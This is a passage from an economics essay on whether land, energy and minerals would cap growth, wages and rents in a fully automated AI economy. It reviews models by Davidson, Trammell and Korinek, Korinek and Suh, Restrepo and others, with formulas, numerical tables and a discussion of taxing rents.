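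Roodman's own results partly support this view. When he used only earlier data to forecast each observation, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts, while output since 1990 has been below the 30th. A burst of growth followed by a slowdown fits that pattern better than steady acceleration does. Davidson also refitted the model to parts of the series. Using data up to 1600, the model still predicted acceleration, but so little that explosive growth would not arrive until 2951. Using only data since 1800, it predicted explosive growth in 2213.

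It is therefore doubtful that growth accelerated smoothly for 10,000 years. But even a one-time jump in the growth rate would undermine the claim that fixed land keeps growth slow, because between 1400 and 1900 the growth rate of world output rose about tenfold while land area hardly changed.

### Davidson's argument from history to AI

Davidson uses Kremer's mechanism, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This loop operated for most of history, but the fall in fertility after about 1880 broke it in the richer countries, and growth there has since been roughly constant. If machines that can replace human workers restore the loop, Davidson expects growth to accelerate again, and he puts the probability that it becomes explosive at more than one in three.

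This argument depends on why the acceleration stopped. Perhaps ideas became so hard to find in the twentieth century that growth would have leveled off even with a growing supply of workers. Davidson tested this by comparing models with very different research returns. When population grew with output, growth accelerated under both the generous returns that Jones used for the long run and the poor returns in modern US data. When population grew independently of output, growth was exponential in either case. He concludes that the change in fertility was probably decisive. But with the poor returns, growth accelerates only if the land share is below about a third, and farming societies may not have met that condition.

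Davidson's models treat land as a constant quantity with a constant exponent. He says it can also stand for other natural resources, such as the yearly supply of solar energy. In his main numerical example, land's exponent is 0.1 in both production and research, so the left-hand side of his condition is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. He rounds the right-hand side to 3. He describes including land as a conservative choice.

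Today's economy fails the same test by a wide margin. If capital's exponent is 0.4 in production and in research, the left-hand side is $0.4/0.6$, or 0.67. It would reach 3 only if capital's share rose to 75% in both. Automation could raise the share gradually, so growth could start to accelerate before machines could do every task.

The prediction depends on a theory that economists have had little chance to test under the relevant conditions. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century, as models of this kind imply. But he acknowledges that workers have not multiplied with output during that time, so the period with good data provides little evidence about how an economy behaves when they do.

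### What the condition leaves out

The condition treats $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as constants, but Trammell and Korinek note that $\beta$ must eventually rise without bound if there are only so many useful technologies to discover. Technical progress then stops, and an automated economy with land approaches a plateau, as in the earlier example without technical progress. Any technology discovered before progress stopped would make the plateau higher.

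There may also be a limit to how fast research can go. Some experiments have to follow one another, and clinical trials and crops can't be rushed. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which the rate of technical progress approaches a maximum, however much effort goes into research. Growth then can't be hyperbolic, but it can still be explosive. If technology could never improve by more than 2% a year, an economy with a fixed share of 5% would eventually grow at 40% a year. Trammell and Korinek add that AI might raise the maximum, since large AI systems may coordinate better than many separate human researchers.

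The most important omission is that land's share of income may change. In the example with a 5% share, output grows several hundredfold on the same land before growth reaches 30%. If machines are poor substitutes for land, land's share would rise during that expansion. Once it passed about 32%, the inequality would reverse and growth would begin to slow. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before that point, because the share would start so low.

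## What if machinery cannot replace the fixed input?

If the fixed factor's share of income stays at 5%, as it would in a Cobb-Douglas economy, output can still grow a great deal. But if machines and land are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, landowners receive a growing share of income as machines multiply. Economists usually study this case with a constant-elasticity production function, in which the elasticity can have any value but does not change as the economy grows.

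### The ceiling on output

Let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution and $\phi_0$ the present fixed share. Measure machinery $K$, land $W$ and output $Y$ as multiples of their present levels. Then

$$Y = \left[(1-\phi_0)\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \phi_0\,W^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

With $\sigma$ below one, the exponent on $K$ is negative, so the machinery term shrinks toward zero as machinery accumulates. Only the land term remains, and output can never exceed

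$$Y_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{\phi_0}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} W.$$

The reason is easier to see from the fixed share, which in this model is

$$\phi = \phi_0\left(\frac{Y}{W}\right)^{\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}.$$

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is one, so land's share of income doubles whenever output doubles. A share that starts at 5% reaches 100% when output has grown 20-fold, and output cannot grow further because landowners cannot receive more than all income. At an elasticity of 0.25, each doubling of output multiplies the share by eight, and the ceiling is only 2.7 times present output. At 0.8, each doubling raises the share by just 19%, and the ceiling is 160,000 times present output.

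Trammell and Korinek, citing earlier work by Korinek and Stiglitz, note that the fixed factor's share of income rises to one. Near the ceiling, another machine adds almost nothing to output, so its owner earns almost nothing from it.

The table assumes a starting share of 5% and no improvement in the productivity of land. All figures are multiples of present output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with twice the machinery | Output with 100 times the machinery | Ceiling | Output when the fixed share reaches 32% |
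|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 17 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.93 | 66 | 160,000 | 1,700 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.93 | 79 | None | Never |

After one doubling of machinery, the four economies are hard to tell apart. Past growth is therefore weak evidence about the elasticity unless the ratio of machinery to the fixed input changed a lot.

The last column shows when the feedback from automated research would stop speeding up technical progress if net research returns are 0.32. At an elasticity of 0.25, that happens before output doubles. The 32% limit applies if research improves both land and machines. If it improves only machines, the limit is about 24%, and the economy reaches it when output is 1.7, 4.8 and 550 times its present level.

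A larger starting share also lowers the ceilings. With 10% instead of 5%, they are 2.2, 10 and 10,000 times present output.

An economy would normally stop growing before it reached its ceiling, because worn-out machines need replacing. With the saving, depreciation and starting capital of the earlier examples and no technical progress, growth stops at 2.5, 8.6 and 115 times present output. Better or cheaper machines would raise output further, but never past the ceiling.

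### Technology that gets more from land

Resource-augmenting technology raises the ceiling. If $Z$ measures how much useful service each unit of land provides, then $ZW$ replaces $W$ in the formulas above. Doubling $Z$ doubles the highest possible output, just as doubling the amount of land would.

Trammell and Korinek include this technology in a model with three gross complements: capital, labor made more productive by technology, and land $W$ made more productive by $Z$. Full automation lets investment expand the first two without limit. Long-run output is then roughly proportional to $ZW$, and since land is fixed, output can grow only as fast as $Z$.

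The fixed share depends on the ratio of output to $ZW$, so it stays constant only if $Z$ grows as fast as output. Suppose output grows by 30% a year and the elasticity is 0.5. If $Z$ does not improve, the fixed share rises from 5% to 32% in seven years. If $Z$ improves by 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now, the same rise takes eight years. If $Z$ improves by 20% a year, it takes 23 years, during which output grows about 440-fold. Explosive growth would therefore need much faster resource-saving progress than the present economy requires.

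Automated research might supply the necessary technical progress, but the feedback loop weakens as the fixed input's share rises. A 1% improvement in the productivity of all inputs eventually supports 20% more research when that share is 5%, but only about 1% more when it is close to one. With a share close to one, technical progress keeps accelerating only if net research returns exceed one. If returns were 0.32, each further doubling of output would cut the growth rate by 77%. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth may eventually slow even if machines do all the production and research.

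Growth can still accelerate at first because the fixed input's share starts so low, but how much it accelerates depends heavily on the elasticity. In the earlier example, growth is 4.2% just after automation, net research returns are 0.32, and technology improves land and machines equally. In the Cobb-Douglas case, growth passes 30% after about 65 years. At an elasticity of 0.8, it peaks at about 24% after 80 years. At 0.5, it peaks at about 6% after 35 years, and at 0.25 it never gets above 5%.

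So if the inputs are gross complements, growth can accelerate for decades without ever becoming explosive. Growth peaks before the fixed input's share reaches 32%, because the rising share slows the economy while technical progress is still speeding up. Better research returns help if the elasticity is high enough. With net research returns of 0.6, growth passes 30% in a little under 50 years if the elasticity is 0.8, but still peaks below 10% if the elasticity is 0.5.

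Very cheap machine workers could make growth explosive from the start at any elasticity, though perhaps not for long. In the earlier example with cheap machines, growth took fifty years to fall from 32% to 25%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would fall to about 12% within ten years. Output would still have grown tenfold by then.

There may also be a physical limit to $Z$. Leiva, Ramirez and Schramski (2018), in *A theoretical framework to consider energy transfers within growth theory*, argue that one energy source can replace another but nothing can replace energy itself. Efficiency can reduce the energy needed to make a product, but only to a physical minimum, which chemistry sets for ammonia. This firmly limits how many tonnes of ammonia can be made, but limits the value of output less, because people can spend more of their income on things that need little energy.

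### How easily firms replace energy

The evidence Trammell and Korinek cite on this question concerns energy, because sunlight and fuel deposits enter production mainly as energy. A limit on the energy supply would matter much less if firms could easily substitute machinery for energy.

Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2006), in *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand*, combined 156 estimates from 21 studies of industrialized countries. Their measure was the percentage rise in the ratio of capital to energy when energy becomes 1% more expensive. They used regression to separate real differences from differences in method, such as whether a study allowed for technical change. Studies that follow an industry over time mostly capture quick responses, while studies that compare different places at one date may capture responses that took decades. On that reading, they calculated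 three elasticities:

| Horizon | Type of data | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Short run | Time series | 0.64 | 0.40-0.89 |
| Medium run | Panel (many units over time) | 0.89 | 0.64-1.14 |
| Long run | Cross-section (many units at one date) | 1.21 | 0.70-1.73 |

The interval for the long-run elasticity includes values that would cap output and values that would not. If the fixed input's share starts at 5%, an elasticity of 0.70 would cap output at about 1,100 times its present level, while an elasticity of one or more would not cap it. The long-run estimate also rests on little evidence, because only two of the 21 studies, with 11 of the 156 estimates, used cross-section data.

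The journal version, Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2008), also found large possibilities for substitution, especially in the long run in North America. Stern (2009), in *Interfuel Substitution*, gives the 2008 base-case averages as 0.22, 0.59 and 0.85 for the three types of data, close to the 2006 base case of 0.26, 0.51 and 0.83. The higher figures in the table come from adding 0.38 to each, the amount by which estimates rise when a study allows technical change to favor some inputs over others. That correction moves the long-run elasticity from below one to above one, so whether output has a ceiling depends on this choice of method.

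Stern also questions the link between data type and time horizon. Time-series studies can measure long-run relationships if the variables move together over time and the model is suitable. The other studies' estimates may differ just because their larger samples make them less biased. The gap between the estimates is therefore weaker evidence of slow adjustment than it looks.

Some of the adjustment seems to take time, though. Koetse and colleagues could not detect any short-run increase in firms' demand for capital when energy became more expensive. In the long run, a 10% rise in the price of energy raised that demand by about 5%, which suggests that firms eventually buy machinery to save energy.

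In a fully automated economy, capital and labor would both be machines, so the more relevant question is how easily the two together can replace energy. Van der Werf (2007), in *Production Functions for Climate Policy Modeling*, estimated this for seven industries in 12 rich countries between 1978 and 1996. He assumed that firms minimize costs, and he estimated the elasticity of substitution by relating yearly changes in energy use per unit of output to yearly changes in relative prices. The elasticities ranged from 0.16 to 0.62 by industry and from 0.15 to 0.61 by country. He could rule out an elasticity of one in every case, but he could not rule out zero for Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden or the transport equipment industry.

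Taken at face value, these elasticities imply ceilings between 1.7 and about 130 times present output. But yearly changes mostly reflect what firms can do with the equipment they already have, so the estimates are weak evidence about an expansion that lasts a century. They also depend on how the model groups the inputs. When van der Werf combined capital with energy first and then added labor, the elasticity between capital and energy was between 0.8 and 1.0, though that version fit the data much worse.

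His model also separates substitution from technical progress. It implies that energy-augmenting technology improved by 1.2-2.7% a year, fastest in the energy-intensive basic metals industry.

### Energy-saving technology after the oil shocks

The oil shocks of the 1970s are a better test of whether technology responds when a resource becomes scarce. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) models US output from 1949 to 2009 as a constant-elasticity function of fossil energy and a Cobb-Douglas combination of capital and labor.

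Given the elasticity, economists can use prices and quantities to calculate how fast energy-saving technology improved. Hassler and colleagues estimated the elasticity by finding the value that made technology change as smoothly as possible from year to year. With an elasticity of 0.8, energy-saving technology would have improved more than 500-fold between 1980 and 1998 and then lost most of that gain, which is absurd. Their best estimate was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero.

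The evidence for this is that when the price of fossil fuel jumped, firms went on using nearly as much of it, so its share of income rose and fell with its price. In later work, the same economists set the elasticity at 0.02. With a starting share of 5%, that would put the ceiling just 6% above present output.

Output has nevertheless grown far more than that since the 1970s, while fossil energy use per worker has fallen. Hassler and colleagues attribute this to energy-saving technology, which improved by 0.15% a year before 1973 and by 2.44% a year afterwards. Progress was fastest between 1973 and 1981, at 3.69% a year, and slowed to 1.80% when energy prices fell. The timing is good evidence that high prices direct research toward saving energy.

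When the trend growth of energy-saving technology was high, that of technology for capital and labor tended to be low. A one-point increase in the growth of capital and labor technology went with a 1.23-point decrease in the growth of energy-saving technology. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a limited supply of research moving between the two. The correlation is consistent with that, but the productivity slowdown of the 1970s may have had other causes.

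Their method also counts nearly all long-run saving as technical progress, because it assumes almost no substitution is possible. If a factory replaced an old furnace with an efficient model that had been on sale for years, the saving would be counted as better technology. The distinction matters for an automated economy because buying an existing design takes only investment, while inventing a new one takes research that may get harder over time.

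In Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's model, directed research can keep energy's share of income stable, at a level that depends on how much other progress the economy must give up to save energy. The 2012 version put the long-run share near one half if fossil fuel was the only source of energy, and just under 30% if there was an alternative. The published article, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), instead concludes that the share stays modest. The parameters that the same economists reuse in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) imply about 7%. The 32% limit for accelerating progress is well below one half but well above 7%. The results differ because of the estimate of this tradeoff between saving energy and other progress, which is based on a few decades of data for one country.

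For metals, the evidence is less direct. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* shows that resource prices swing from year to year about as much as the US stock market, as we would expect if users could not quickly switch to something else. Yet the real prices of lead, zinc and copper have shown no visible upward trend since the Second World War. Substitution, material-saving technology or cheaper mining could explain this, so we cannot infer the elasticity of substitution from the price trend alone.

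### Would an automated economy have time to adjust?

The US economy had decades to adapt to expensive oil. An economy growing by 30% a year would expand far more before it could adapt, so the low short-run elasticities could apply to much more of its growth.

If energy supply were fixed and the elasticity close to zero, energy-saving technology would have to improve by about 30% a year to sustain that growth, eight times the rate of 1973-81. The required improvement would be smaller if energy supply could grow. In one version of the model in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, the economy makes renewable energy from ordinary goods and a fixed factor such as land, each with an exponent of 0.5. Energy supply then grows about half as fast as output, and the required improvement falls to about 14% a year. The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption. If investment could expand energy supply in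 proportion to output, growth would need no energy-saving progress until sites or sunlight ran short.

Fast growth would also speed up some of the adjustment, because firms choose how much energy a machine needs when they buy it. If the stock of machines grows by 30% each year and 5% wear out, about 60% of machines are less than three years old. At 3% growth, the figure is just over 20%. An automated economy could therefore adopt efficient designs much faster than the United States did after 1973, as long as research produced them fast enough.

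## What happens to wages and rents in task-based models with a fixed factor?

Human labor soon becomes negligible in the growth models discussed so far, so they are little help in working out what workers earn during the transition. Task-based models divide work into many tasks that machines become able to do one after another. Growth can then be limited by a scarcity of workers for the tasks that only people can do, which raises wages, or by a scarcity of land and other natural resources that every task needs, which raises rents.

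### How automation raises wages and then lowers them

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model output as a combination of many tasks that are gross complements. At first only people can do a given task. Once firms automate it, one machine can replace one worker. Let $b$ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Firms spread their $K$ machines evenly over those tasks and their $L$ workers over the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is

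$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{b^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-b)^2}{L}}.$$

The table applies this formula to an economy with 400 machines and 100 workers, as machines become able to do more tasks but their number stays the same.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return per machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 250 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 320 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 400 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 471 | 1.99 | 0.68 |
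| 80% or more | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which were holding back output. But as automation continues, the same 100 workers crowd into fewer tasks, so each adds less. Wages peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks. Once machines can do 80%, every task has as many machines or workers as any other, so one more worker is worth as much as one more machine. Automating the remaining tasks changes nothing because people are no longer scarce.

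Capital accumulation can prevent this fall in wages, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Aghion and colleagues describe an example in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines eventually do almost everything, yet workers still receive about two thirds of all income. The human tasks are "weak links", essential to output and hard to expand, so their price keeps rising relative to the price of what machines make.

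How fast firms can automate before wages fall depends on how fast capital grows. With the parameter values in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), capital can grow by up to 18% a year. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. Wage growth is fastest when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks a year. If they automate more than 18% a year, capital can't keep up, and wages fall until a worker earns no more than a machine.

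In another of their simulations, AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail of human tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make labor scarce again. The recovery depends on continuing to add machines, which is harder if every task needs a natural resource.

### Korinek and Suh's model with a mineral

Korinek and Suh add an input $M$, which stands for minerals or matter in general. They count computer chips as capital, but not the raw materials in them. Let $X$ be the combined output of all tasks and $\phi$ the resource's share of income. Then

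$$Y = A\,X^{1-\phi}M^{\phi}.$$

As long as labor is scarce, a formula like the one above gives $X$. Labor is scarce if the number of machines per worker exceeds $b/(1-b)$, the ratio of automated to human tasks. If machines can do 80% of tasks, for example, there must be more than four machines per worker. Otherwise some people work alongside machines on the same tasks, and $X$ is simply $K+L$. Workers and machines then earn the same:

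$$w = R = (1-\phi)\,A\left(\frac{M}{K+L}\right)^{\phi}.$$

The mineral doesn't change the number of machines per worker at which labor stops being scarce, but it makes wages peak slightly earlier because each increase in $X$ raises output by less. In the economy with 400 machines, a resource share of 10% moves the peak from 55% of tasks to 54%.

The mineral matters far more for how much capital people will accumulate. It makes the return on a machine keep falling as more are added, whereas without it the return can stay high however many there are. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, 10% of machines wear out each year and savers want a further 4% for waiting, so they stop adding machines once the return falls to 14%, which limits the number of machines.

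Automation has no such ceiling. Suppose the economy never has more than nine machines per worker. Labor then stops being scarce by the time machines can do 90% of tasks. If they can do 61% today and 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, reaching 90% takes about 140 years. Some tasks may always need a person, but they will be too few to keep labor scarce. Korinek and Suh use this idea to prove that labor loses its scarcity in finite time whenever the automated fraction approaches 100%, even if it never gets there.

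They also simulate an economy with a resource share of 10%, in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Output then levels off as capital approaches its ceiling.

The dates depend heavily on the inputs. Like the plateau of an economy with fixed land, the ceiling is very sensitive to technology. At a resource share of 10%, doubling $A$ raises it about a thousandfold. With the parameter values from the paper's other simulations (one unit of the mineral, and automation of 1% of the remaining tasks a year), labor would stay scarce for about a thousand years, so the 25-year figure must reflect different values, such as a much scarcer mineral or faster automation. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is not much use as a forecast.

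Output stagnates in this model because Korinek and Suh hold technology constant, and labor's loss of scarcity depends on the same assumption. If technology improves by 1% a year and the resource share is 10%, capital can grow by 10% a year under the long-run growth formula. People then stay scarce, and wages keep rising, as long as firms automate less than 10% of the remaining tasks each year. So wages can keep rising despite a fixed factor if some tasks always need people and technology keeps improving fast enough. Later in the paper, Korinek and Suh let machines improve technology and find that this can raise the returns to all inputs, including labor, but that version of the model doesn't include a mineral.

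Korinek and Suh conclude only that scarce inputs "may exacerbate" the decline in wages, in the abstract of the 2024 version listed by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their model supports this cautious wording better than it would support a firm prediction.

### How far could wages fall?

In Korinek and Suh's calibration without a mineral, a worker earns 1.40 units of output at the start and 0.50 after full automation. When the mineral is included and technology is constant, the number of machines grows until each one earns 0.14, and the wage eventually falls to 0.14 too.

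These levels depend on how many machines it takes to replace a person. Trammell and Korinek point out that data on today's economy cannot determine this number, because two versions of the model can fit the data equally well and still imply very different wages after full automation. For instance, with the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and Suh use, a version with a final wage four times as high would fit the same data. Korinek and Suh's finding that wages first rise is more reliable, because on today's margin automating another task has the same effect as making labor more productive.

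### Can wages rise if machines can do everything?

Suppose machines can do every task and technology keeps improving. If production doesn't need land and one worker always does the work of one machine, a 1% improvement in the productivity of both raises wages by 1%. Trammell and Korinek show that fixed land eventually cancels this gain. At a land share of 5%, the improvement eventually supports 20% more machines, which lowers the value of each machine and each worker by about 1% and returns wages to their earlier level. If productivity improves by 1% every year, output can therefore grow by 20% a year while wages stagnate.

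If technology improves only machines, wages can do better or worse than that, depending on how closely machines resemble workers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity of substitution between machines and people. Trammell and Korinek's wage equation implies that wages grow at the rate

$$g_w = \left(1-\frac{1-1/\varepsilon}{1-\phi}\right)g_Y.$$

Wages therefore rise only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\phi$, which is 20 when the land share is 5%. The table shows long-run wage growth if output grows by 10% a year.

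| Elasticity between machines and people | No land | Land share of 5% | Land share of 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | -1.3% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0% | -1.9% |
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | -0.5% | -2.5% |

When the land share is 5%, land makes wages fall rather than rise only if machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people. Land makes little difference at lower elasticities of substitution.

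Full automation does not imply perfect substitution, since some customers may still prefer a human nurse, priest or athlete. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages are unchanged once capital has adjusted. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain from trading with them, although the natives who compete with them most directly may lose. These results hold only when labor and capital are the only inputs. If land is fixed, even immigrants with the same skills lower wages, as in Malthus's theory.

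### What if computing power needs scarce energy?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives wages from the cost of computing. He assumes that computers could do any work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy and delivering goods are plausible examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests hospitality, design and the arts as examples.

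In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely with people, because automating it is not worth the computing power. In either case, the cost of the computing power that could do a job caps the wage. If the computing power to replace an hour of a person's work costs 30 dollars, no firm will pay a person 40 dollars for that hour.

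Labor's share of income then falls toward zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second and that the world's computers can perform $10^{21}$, as much as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations per second, which would make the combined computing power of all human brains negligible by comparison.

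Even so, he proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages cannot end up below their level before automation. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI, where they would produce and earn what they did before. In a competitive economy, their work must be worth at least that much in the wider economy, since otherwise moving them to the zone would raise total output.

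This argument fails once land is included, because people in the zone would need some of it and would have to outbid the machines' owners. Restrepo acknowledges this, but notes that the sum of wages and the returns to land would still rise. That rise can be unequal. Suppose people do all the work at first and land receives a constant 5% of income. Investment then expands the workforce a thousandfold by adding machines that are perfect substitutes for people, while technology stays constant.

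| Recipient | Income before | Income after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers | 95 | 67 |
| Landowners | 5 | 3,540 |
| Owners of machines | 0 | 67,200 |

Wages fall by 29%, while the combined income of workers and landowners rises 36-fold. Whether people gain therefore depends on whether they own land or machines. Restrepo expects workers' losses to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. This argument is more convincing for energy than for land area.

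Scarce energy could also protect workers if computers need it much more than people do. Expensive electricity would slow the growth of computing power, so labor's share would fall more slowly. It might even stop falling, because Restrepo's conclusion that the share goes to zero requires computing power to grow without limit. But a shortage that also made food, housing and transport more expensive would hurt workers directly. Which effect is larger depends on how much energy a person needs compared with a computer doing the same job.

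Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, explores the case in which computing power reaches a limit. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, walking and handling objects are easy for people but take computers an enormous number of operations. People continue to do some of an essential physical task if computing power stops growing before computers can take it over, or if no amount of computing power could automate it. With Cobb-Douglas production and a physical task that no computer can do, labor's long-run share of income equals the exponent on physical work.

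The computing cost of automation varies by task in Restrepo's model, so Bara mistakenly presents this result as correcting an assumption that every task costs the same to automate. Restrepo does assume that every cost is finite and that computing power can grow without limit, and Bara's result depends on dropping one of these assumptions.

In Bara's numerical example, both assumptions hold, and labor's share still ends at zero. It falls from 100% to 50% after 11.5 years, when computers take over cognitive work, and reaches zero after about 92 years, when they take over physical work as well. The delay also depends on a low starting figure of $10^{22}$ operations per year. If the example started from Restrepo's figure of $10^{21}$ per second, or about $3 \times 10^{28}$ per year, computers could do the physical work after about 17 years. But the example includes only about 500,000 full-time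 workers, and a realistic number would make that date later. The example is therefore weak evidence about timing, but limits on energy or land could still preserve some human work by limiting computers.

### Who receives the income when land becomes scarce?

In Korinek and Suh's model and in the example above, the resource's share of income stays constant, so nearly all of labor's former share goes to the owners of machines rather than to landowners. Rents still grow as fast as output, even though landowners do nothing to earn the increase.

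If machines and land are gross complements, landowners gain more and workers lose more than they would if land's share of income stayed constant. Suppose machines expand the workforce tenfold. With a constant land share of 5%, wages fall by 11% and total rent rises ninefold. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and land is instead 0.5, wages fall by 52%, rent rises almost 48-fold, and landowners' share of income rises from 5% to 34%.

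Earlier work by Korinek and Stiglitz, on which Trammell and Korinek draw, treats this as a redistribution between owners of labor and owners of land. One more machine worker adds about as much to output as it earns, so the total income of everyone else barely changes. But it lowers the wage, so landowners gain about what existing workers lose. Wages can recover if investment can expand every other input to catch up with labor, but they cannot recover this way when one of those inputs is land, because its supply is fixed.

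Workers also need land to live on. In the example with a thousandfold larger workforce, a worker's wage falls by 29% while the rent on a plot rises 708-fold, so a day's wage rents one-thousandth as much land as before. Better technology would raise wages and rents by the same percentage in this model, so it would not make land more affordable. People who work in a city might move to cheaper homes farther out and spend more time commuting. Wages measured in manufactured goods would not reflect this loss. The thousandfold drop assumes that all land is equally useful to machines, but data centers do not need to be where people want to live.

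The fixed factor could also be a skill that machines complement but most workers can't acquire. Trammell and Korinek note that the same equations apply in this case. People with that skill would earn the rising rents, and inequality among workers would grow.

### Taxing the rents

A tax on machines makes people build fewer of them, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, therefore distinguish the normal return on an investment, which investors need to make it worthwhile, from rents, which are any return above that. They recommend taxing rents heavily where governments can identify them. Their examples of fixed factors include unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets.

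Such a tax could compensate workers. In the example with a thousandfold larger workforce, workers lose 28 units of income and landowners receive 3,540, so a tax of less than 1% of rent would cover the loss. After a tenfold expansion with the same constant land share, the tax would have to be about 23% of rent, because rents have grown much less.

Land taxes cannot replace the taxes governments now collect from labor, however. If land earns 5% of national income, even a 100% tax on land rent would raise only that 5%. Korinek and Lockwood agree that taxes on fixed factors raise limited revenue today, but expect them to become more valuable as labor's share declines. The maximum revenue from a wage tax, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100%. While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on consumption taxes, with rent taxes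 as a supplement.

Rents are also hard to tell from other income. The value of a building site includes the value of drains and roads that somebody had to pay for, and a very high profit may be compensation for a risk that happened to pay off. A government could in theory tax only the rents of companies by letting the companies deduct all investment immediately, but it would then have to share their losses as well as their profits.

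Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely. But investment can expand computing power, so Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing it early on would discourage people from building more. If electricity or sites are scarce instead, taxing the rents they earn would avoid this problem.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems eventually act on their own behalf and use most output for purposes other than human consumption. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, though taxes on rents would remain useful. In a simple model, they find that the best yearly tax on the capital of such systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%.

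Machines in that economy would compete with people as buyers of land and energy, not only as workers. People might sell their land because the machines could earn more from it or were more patient, and later be unable to afford to buy it back. One proposed safeguard is to give people permanent rights to some land and energy, which they could not sell, so that they could keep using both however high prices rose. An income that rose with those prices would protect them similarly.

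## How large are the income shares of land, energy and minerals, and can they be extrapolated?

Most of the examples so far assume that fixed factors earn 5% of income, but the measured share may be a little lower. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, found that natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, recently about 3%, with no trend since 1970. Trammell and Korinek cite this result when they judge a hard resource limit unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

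If fixed factors' share of income stays at 3%, technical progress of 1% a year eventually produces growth of 33% a year in a fully automated economy, compared with 20% if the share stays at 5%. But the share could change a great deal by the time the economy has grown a hundredfold.

### What the 3% includes

Eden and Kuruc add up two kinds of rent. They use World Bank estimates of resource rents, which are roughly sales revenue minus the cost of extraction, for timber, minerals, coal, oil and gas. For farmland, they multiply the value of crops and of cattle, sheep and goat products by land's share of farming costs, which the US Department of Agriculture estimates at 20-30%. Land is still a large part of farming costs, but farming has become a small part of the economy. If farm output is 4% of GDP and land earns a quarter of that, farmland earns 1% of GDP.

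Energy spending is usually larger than energy rent because it covers the whole price. If a barrel of oil sells for 70 dollars and costs 40 to extract, spending is 70 and rent is 30. The other 40 pays for workers, rigs and pipelines, all of which a fully automated economy could build. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, put world spending on crude oil at 1.8% of GDP in 1972 and 7.6% in 1979, and US electricity sales at roughly 4% of GDP. These shares are not fixed, and adding the oil and electricity figures would count some fuel twice, since the price of electricity includes the power plant's fuel bill.

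The biggest omission from the 3% is urban land. Eden and Kuruc exclude it because people can make more of it by building on other land, and because its value comes from the buildings and people around it. A developer can turn a field at the edge of a city into building plots, so the field's price already reflects the scarcity of land itself. A downtown plot costs much more, mostly because it is near other people. This is a good reason to exclude urban land when asking whether land limits factories and data centers, which can go elsewhere, but a weaker one when asking what happens to workers, who have to live somewhere and pay the higher price.

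National accounts don't report urban land's share separately. They include rent on the land under offices in profits or rental income, and rent on the land under owner-occupied homes in the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves. Counting all housing costs would overstate land's share, because much of that money pays for buildings. Economists therefore have to separate the value of the land from the value of the buildings, then multiply the land value by a rate of return. If urban land were worth one year's GDP and returned 5%, it would add 5 percentage points to the fixed share, more than all the resources in Eden and Kuruc's total. Raising the share from 3% to 8% would lower the long-run growth rate in the example above from 33% to 12.5%.

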